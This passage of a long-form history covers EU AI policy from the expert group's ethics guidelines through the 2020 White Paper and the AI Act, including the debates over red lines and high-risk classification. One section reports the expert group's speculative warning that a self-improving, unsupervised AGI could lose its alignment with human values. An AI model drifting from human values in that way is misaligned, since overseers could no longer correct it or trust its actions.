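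Outsiders could not easily check the members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of interests because they contained personal data. In the same piece, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, said that Access Now had objected to industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Access Now also received money from technology companies, so a member's funding does not reliably show what it argued for.

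The final text contains something close to a red line. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. But in practice the developer, who usually wants to sell the system, decides whether a trade-off is acceptable.

Metzinger also objected to the term "Trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. Others had made this point during the consultation, and the members had replied that the term also covers the people and organisations around a system. But in an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right and thought that ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart in global competition.

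### Long-term risks

A subsection of the draft on "potential longer-term concerns" gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which might create large amounts of suffering in machines. The second was artificial moral agents, systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, which could make it harder to hold people responsible. The third was a self-improving, unsupervised form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can. The members warned that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. They described these scenarios as speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but thought the potential harm justified research to reduce the uncertainty.

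The members marked this subsection as "highly controversial", and the public comments were just as divided. Smuha reports that the group argued about AGI and moral agents until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether these scenarios were real risks.

The final Guidelines keep a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and recommend assessing them regularly, so AlgorithmWatch exaggerated slightly when it reported that the section had "disappeared completely". But the members moved the examples to a footnote, where they noted that many people consider them unrealistic. They also cut the explanations of what might go wrong, so the final text mentions that some experts worried about AGI but doesn't explain why.

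### The Commission's response and the second round of work

The Commission responded with a Communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on the day the Guidelines were published. The Commission supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies and others to apply them, but made clear that they created no new legal obligations. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and rarely devotes a Communication to a group's report.

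The Commission called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that would give European companies a competitive advantage. That advantage depends on whether customers can recognise ethical AI and will pay for it. A company that tests its hiring software for bias and pays for audits has costs that a careless competitor avoids, and under voluntary guidelines the competitor can still claim to be ethical.

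The expert group published its policy advice on 26 June 2019. Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group publishes AI policy and investment recommendations* reports 33 recommendations, ranging from research and education to a single European market for Trustworthy AI. The group went further than in the Guidelines by asking the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider making traceability, auditability and advance oversight compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

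Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist whom Pachl blamed for removing the red lines, was also co-rapporteur for the chapter on governance and regulation, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2019). This makes it harder to see industry as simply opposed to regulation, though agreeing to "explore" and "consider" rules commits a lobbyist to much less than agreeing to a ban.

A trial of the assessment list began on the same day. The members had wanted to test the list on real cases before publishing it but had run out of time, so they proposed the trial instead. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). Participants could fill in an online survey, take part in longer interviews or share examples on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's public forum. More than 350 stakeholders had taken part by the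 time the trial closed on 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

The group finished its work in July 2020 with two publications. One was a report on healthcare, manufacturing and government. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), the members concluded that Europeans were well protected from harm and that the main obstacles to AI were practical. The other publication was the revised Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which also came as a prototype web tool. It was still a voluntary self-assessment, so the company that built a system could be the only one to judge it.

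## The 2020 White Paper and the move towards legislation

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI in her first 100 days in office. She made the promise in *A Union that strives for more*, the programme she presented to Parliament shortly before it voted on her appointment. Parliament had wanted such laws since 2017. About a year before her promise, Viola was still telling MEPs that DG CONNECT planned no AI law, so the push for legislation seems to have come from the political level, well above Heikkilä's unit.

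Von der Leyen's Commission took office on 1 December 2019 and published its White Paper 80 days later, on 19 February 2020. This met her deadline but did not fulfil her promise of legislation, because a White Paper only asks for views on possible policies. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concluded only that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed". According to *European Commission announces need for AI law* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission had never suggested such a law before.

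The Commission's best argument for a law came from the trial of the expert group's assessment list. Feedback showed that existing law already covered some of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Product safety law also had gaps. It generally did not apply to services, and its coverage of software sold separately was unclear. It also dealt mainly with risks present at the time of sale, although a system that learns or receives updates can become dangerous later.

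The Commission also feared that each member state would write its own rules and that companies would face different requirements in every country. This had mostly not happened yet. Malta's certification scheme was voluntary, Denmark had launched a prototype of a data ethics seal, and in Germany an advisory commission had recommended five levels of regulation. The Commission gave no evidence for its other claim, that lack of trust was a main reason why more organisations did not use AI.

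### The ecosystem of excellence

The "ecosystem of excellence" was the half of the White Paper about research, investment and the spread of AI. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion of investment a year over the next decade, the more demanding of its two 2018 versions of the target. To show how far Europe was behind, the White Paper compared the highest estimate of European investment in 2016 with the lowest estimates for North America and Asia. On these figures, North America invested nearly four times as much as Europe, but the ratio could have been almost eight, using the lowest estimate for Europe and the highest for North America.

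The Commission considered none of Europe's AI research centres large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. It proposed a "lighthouse centre" to coordinate them and attract researchers, along with sites for testing new systems. By 2021 the planned centre looked more like a network than a single institute. Huet's slide deck for roboticists, *Robotics in the European AI Strategy*, listed a funding call for networks of centres that would be the lighthouse centre's "pillars". It also described five planned testing facilities, four for particular sectors and one for AI that runs on devices instead of in data centres.

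The Commission planned to fund networks of universities that would offer master's programmes in AI. It also considered turning the expert group's assessment list into a curriculum for developers. To support small firms, each member state was to have at least one Digital Innovation Hub highly specialised in AI. A €100 million pilot fund would buy shares in innovative companies. Much of this extended plans from 2018, including the fund, which the Coordinated Plan had already announced.

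The Commission also wanted public bodies to start using AI "rapidly", with a special focus on healthcare and transport, where it considered the technology mature. The other half of the White Paper gave healthcare and transport as its first two examples of high-risk sectors. The two positions are compatible if safeguards are in place before the systems are used, but the Commission planned to promote adoption immediately, when any law was still years away.

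Heikkilä's OECD biography credits his unit with a part in the ecosystem of excellence but does not mention the ecosystem of trust, the half of the White Paper that dealt with regulation. Speakers usually have no reason to leave out their achievements, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the unit did not lead the work on regulation.

### The partnership on AI, data and robotics

According to the same biography, Heikkilä "was setting up" a new public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics. This is one of the few pieces of work from these years that a source attributes to him and not only to his unit. The Commission announced the partnership in the White Paper. It wanted companies to help set the research agenda and invest alongside the EU, with a commitment from their top management.

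The partnership was to combine the work of SPARC and its big data counterpart, as the Coordinated Plan had suggested. A second version of the formal proposal, *AI, Data and Robotics Partnership* (2020), is dated 4 May 2020, and a joint research agenda followed that September. On 21 May 2021 five associations founded Adra, which represents the partnership's private side, according to Adra (2021). Two of them, euRobotics and the Big Data Value Association, came from the earlier partnerships. The other three, CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI, were networks of AI researchers.

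The new members made the partnership less dependent on the robotics industry than SPARC had been. Robotics was now one of three fields, and Huet urged roboticists to join Adra so that their field would be well represented. She also told them not to "work in silos" and to bring in the industries that would use the robots. Projects funded under the calls she presented had to include a task for working with the partnership and share their results on the AI-on-demand platform planned in 2018.

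### The test for high-risk AI

The "ecosystem of trust" was the half of the White Paper on possible legal rules. The Commission wanted compulsory requirements only for high-risk AI, and proposed a test with two conditions, both of which an application would normally have to meet:

- **A risky sector.** The law would contain a complete list of sectors where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, and the EU would review the list periodically.
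- **A risky use.** The application would also have to be used in a way that makes significant risks likely. Examples were uses that could injure or kill someone, affect a person's legal rights, or have effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission gave hospital appointment software as an example of a use that is not high-risk, even though healthcare is a risky sector. A fault in the software will normally cause a missed or double-booked appointment, so the new requirements would not apply to it, though data protection and other existing law still would. The software could become high-risk if the hospital also used it to decide which patients to see first, because an error might then delay urgent treatment.

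A tool that looks for tumours in scans meets both conditions, since it operates in healthcare and a missed tumour could cost a patient's life. Covington's *European Commission's Plans for AI and Data* (2020) likewise treated an effect on physical health as what could make a digital health product high-risk. The developer of the tool would have had to:

- train it on sufficiently broad and representative data, for instance scans of both women and men
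- keep records of the data and of how it built and tested the tool
- tell hospitals what the tool is for, how accurate it is and under what conditions it works
- make sure that results are reproducible and that the tool copes with errors and attempts to manipulate it
- provide for human oversight, perhaps by having a doctor confirm each result before anyone acts on it

An assessor would check a high-risk AI tool before it went on sale, and might have to repeat the check if the tool continued to learn. Medical software already went through checks as a medical device, and the Commission wanted to add the AI requirements to existing procedures where it could. For AI below the high-risk threshold, it suggested a voluntary quality label. A company that applied for the label would have to comply with its requirements.

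Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment, other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Hiring software, for which the expert group's list had been only voluntary, would therefore have come under binding rules.

These exceptions point to a weakness in the test. Software that a bank uses to decide on loans can do serious harm, but finance was not among the sectors the Commission named, even though one of its examples of human oversight was a person reviewing an AI system's rejection of a credit card application. The list was only illustrative, and the Commission might have added finance later, but if harmful uses occur in most sectors, it is simpler to list the uses.

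### Facial recognition in the draft and the final text

A draft of the White Paper leaked in January 2020. In it, the Commission raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years while it worked out how to assess and manage the risks. Press coverage concentrated on the ban, but the Commission described it in the draft as a far-reaching measure that might hold back the technology, and preferred to rely on existing data protection law.

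The final White Paper did not mention a temporary ban. According to *High-risk AI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the draft had dealt with surveillance technology more fully. The Commission pointed out that EU law already prohibited biometric identification in principle, with limited exceptions, and promised a "broad European debate" on which circumstances, "if any", might justify it in public places. The Commission excluded one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate comparing a traveller's face with the passport photo.

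The idea of a pause still had support in June 2020, when the EU's data protection supervisor backed a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces by features such as face, voice and gait (EDPS, 2020).

### The consultation

The public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, almost four weeks longer than first planned, and drew more than 1,250 replies. Respondents supported the half of the White Paper on excellence. About 90% rated skills as important or very important and 88% said the same of support for research, according to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020). The figures were lower for partnerships with industry (72%) and a special focus on small firms (69%). Few people object to more training, so these lower figures are probably more informative.

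Opinion on regulation was less settled. Wahl's *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (2020) gives these figures:

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fear that AI could violate fundamental rights | 90% |
| Want new rules to cover only high-risk AI | 42.5% |
| Doubt that rules should be limited in this way | 30.6% |
| Want to revise the Product Liability Directive for certain AI risks | 60.7% |
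| Want to adapt national liability rules for all AI | 47% |

The Commission's central proposal did not have majority support, even among people interested enough to reply. Because the respondents chose to take part, the figures do not show what Europeans in general thought.

Industry lobbies were relieved that the Commission did not want to regulate all AI. Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE supported the "targeted and risk-based approach", according to Space Daily's *EU seeks responsible AI to dispel Big Brother fears*. The main complaint was about which AI counted as high-risk. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, wanted a different definition, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. In October 2020 the heads of government also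 asked the Commission to determine clearly which applications were high-risk.

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, conceded that this was "not an easy thing to define". Delcker reported in Politico's AI newsletter that Vestager also said the Commission did not have its answer ready, although many respondents thought it did. The Commission was still considering four options, from voluntary measures to binding law.

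### Who drafted the AI Act

Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer who joined the Commission in 2017, led the drafting. Samila (2024) introduces him as the AI Act's "chief architect and lead author" in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview for IESE Business School. Mazzini told EY that he had spent several months writing a long paper on AI and EU law, and was ready when politicians began asking for legislation.

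Such titles need the same caution as Heikkilä's biographies, because many people work on any EU law, but nothing comparable credits Heikkilä with the Act. A different team also seems to have run the White Paper process. A speaker biography in EuroDIG's *Fighting COVID19 with AI* (2020) describes the economist Martin Ulbrich's AI policy team in DG CONNECT as "in charge" of it. Huet's 2021 slides list Heikkilä's former unit as "Robotics & AI - Innovation & Excellence", which matches the excellence half of the White Paper. The unit had earlier claimed to develop AI policy too, so DG CONNECT had probably split the work by then.

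### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nearly 17 months after von der Leyen took office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) records that the Parliament had by then sent the Commission a complete draft law on the ethics of AI. A revised Coordinated Plan, due by the end of 2020, came out on the same day as the proposal.

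The Commission kept the risk-based approach, most of the requirements and the check before sale, but dropped the two-part test. Instead, an AI system would be high-risk if it was a product that already needed an outside assessment, or a safety component of one, or if its use appeared on a list annexed to the law. The Commission also added outright bans and replaced the quality label with voluntary codes of conduct.

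| Application | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment software | Normally not high-risk | Not on the high-risk list |
| Diagnostic tool | High-risk | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| Recruitment software | High-risk in any sector | High-risk |
| Remote biometric identification | Always high-risk, with a debate to follow | High-risk, and live use by police in public banned with exceptions |
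| Social scoring by public authorities | No specific rule | Banned |
| Chatbots | Possible duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Duty to tell people, unless it is obvious |

Metzinger and his colleagues had failed to get red lines into the expert group's Guidelines, but two years later the Commission proposed legal ones.

The proposal had no rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Mazzini told Samila that the Parliament and the member states added these rules after ChatGPT appeared, with stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". He also doubted that the law had struck the right balance for small companies, which find compliance harder to afford.

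The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But the EU has delayed enforcement of other key provisions after companies complained that these could impede innovation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Axios that the Act already covered AI agents and did not need updating for them.

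### Heikkilä's move to adviser

Heikkilä had probably left the unit by the middle of 2021, though the exact date does not seem to be public. Huet signed her slides as the unit's acting head. The slides are undated, but they cover the April 2021 proposal and refer roboticists to an information day on 29 June. An acting head usually fills a vacancy for a limited time, which suggests that he left in 2021 or not long before. The biography's wording, that he "was setting up" the partnership, suggests that he left before the work was finished, perhaps around the time Adra was founded in May 2021.

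As adviser for AI in DG CONNECT, Heikkilä has worked on the international side of the EU's AI strategy, with individual countries and in international organisations. The OECD page announcing this role still lists his old title, "Head of Unit, Robotics".

Heikkilä's own statements on investment, regulation or international competition from 2019 to April 2021 are hard to trace, though he may well have spoken at events that left no public record. More senior people set out the Commission's line on competition. Two weeks before the White Paper, Vestager's head of cabinet, Kim Jørgensen, said that Europe had "not lost the battle yet" against the United States and China, according to Science|Business' *Europe has ‘not lost the battle yet’ on artificial intelligence* (2020). Jørgensen thought that Europe had enough researchers and good centres but needed more money and proportionate regulation.
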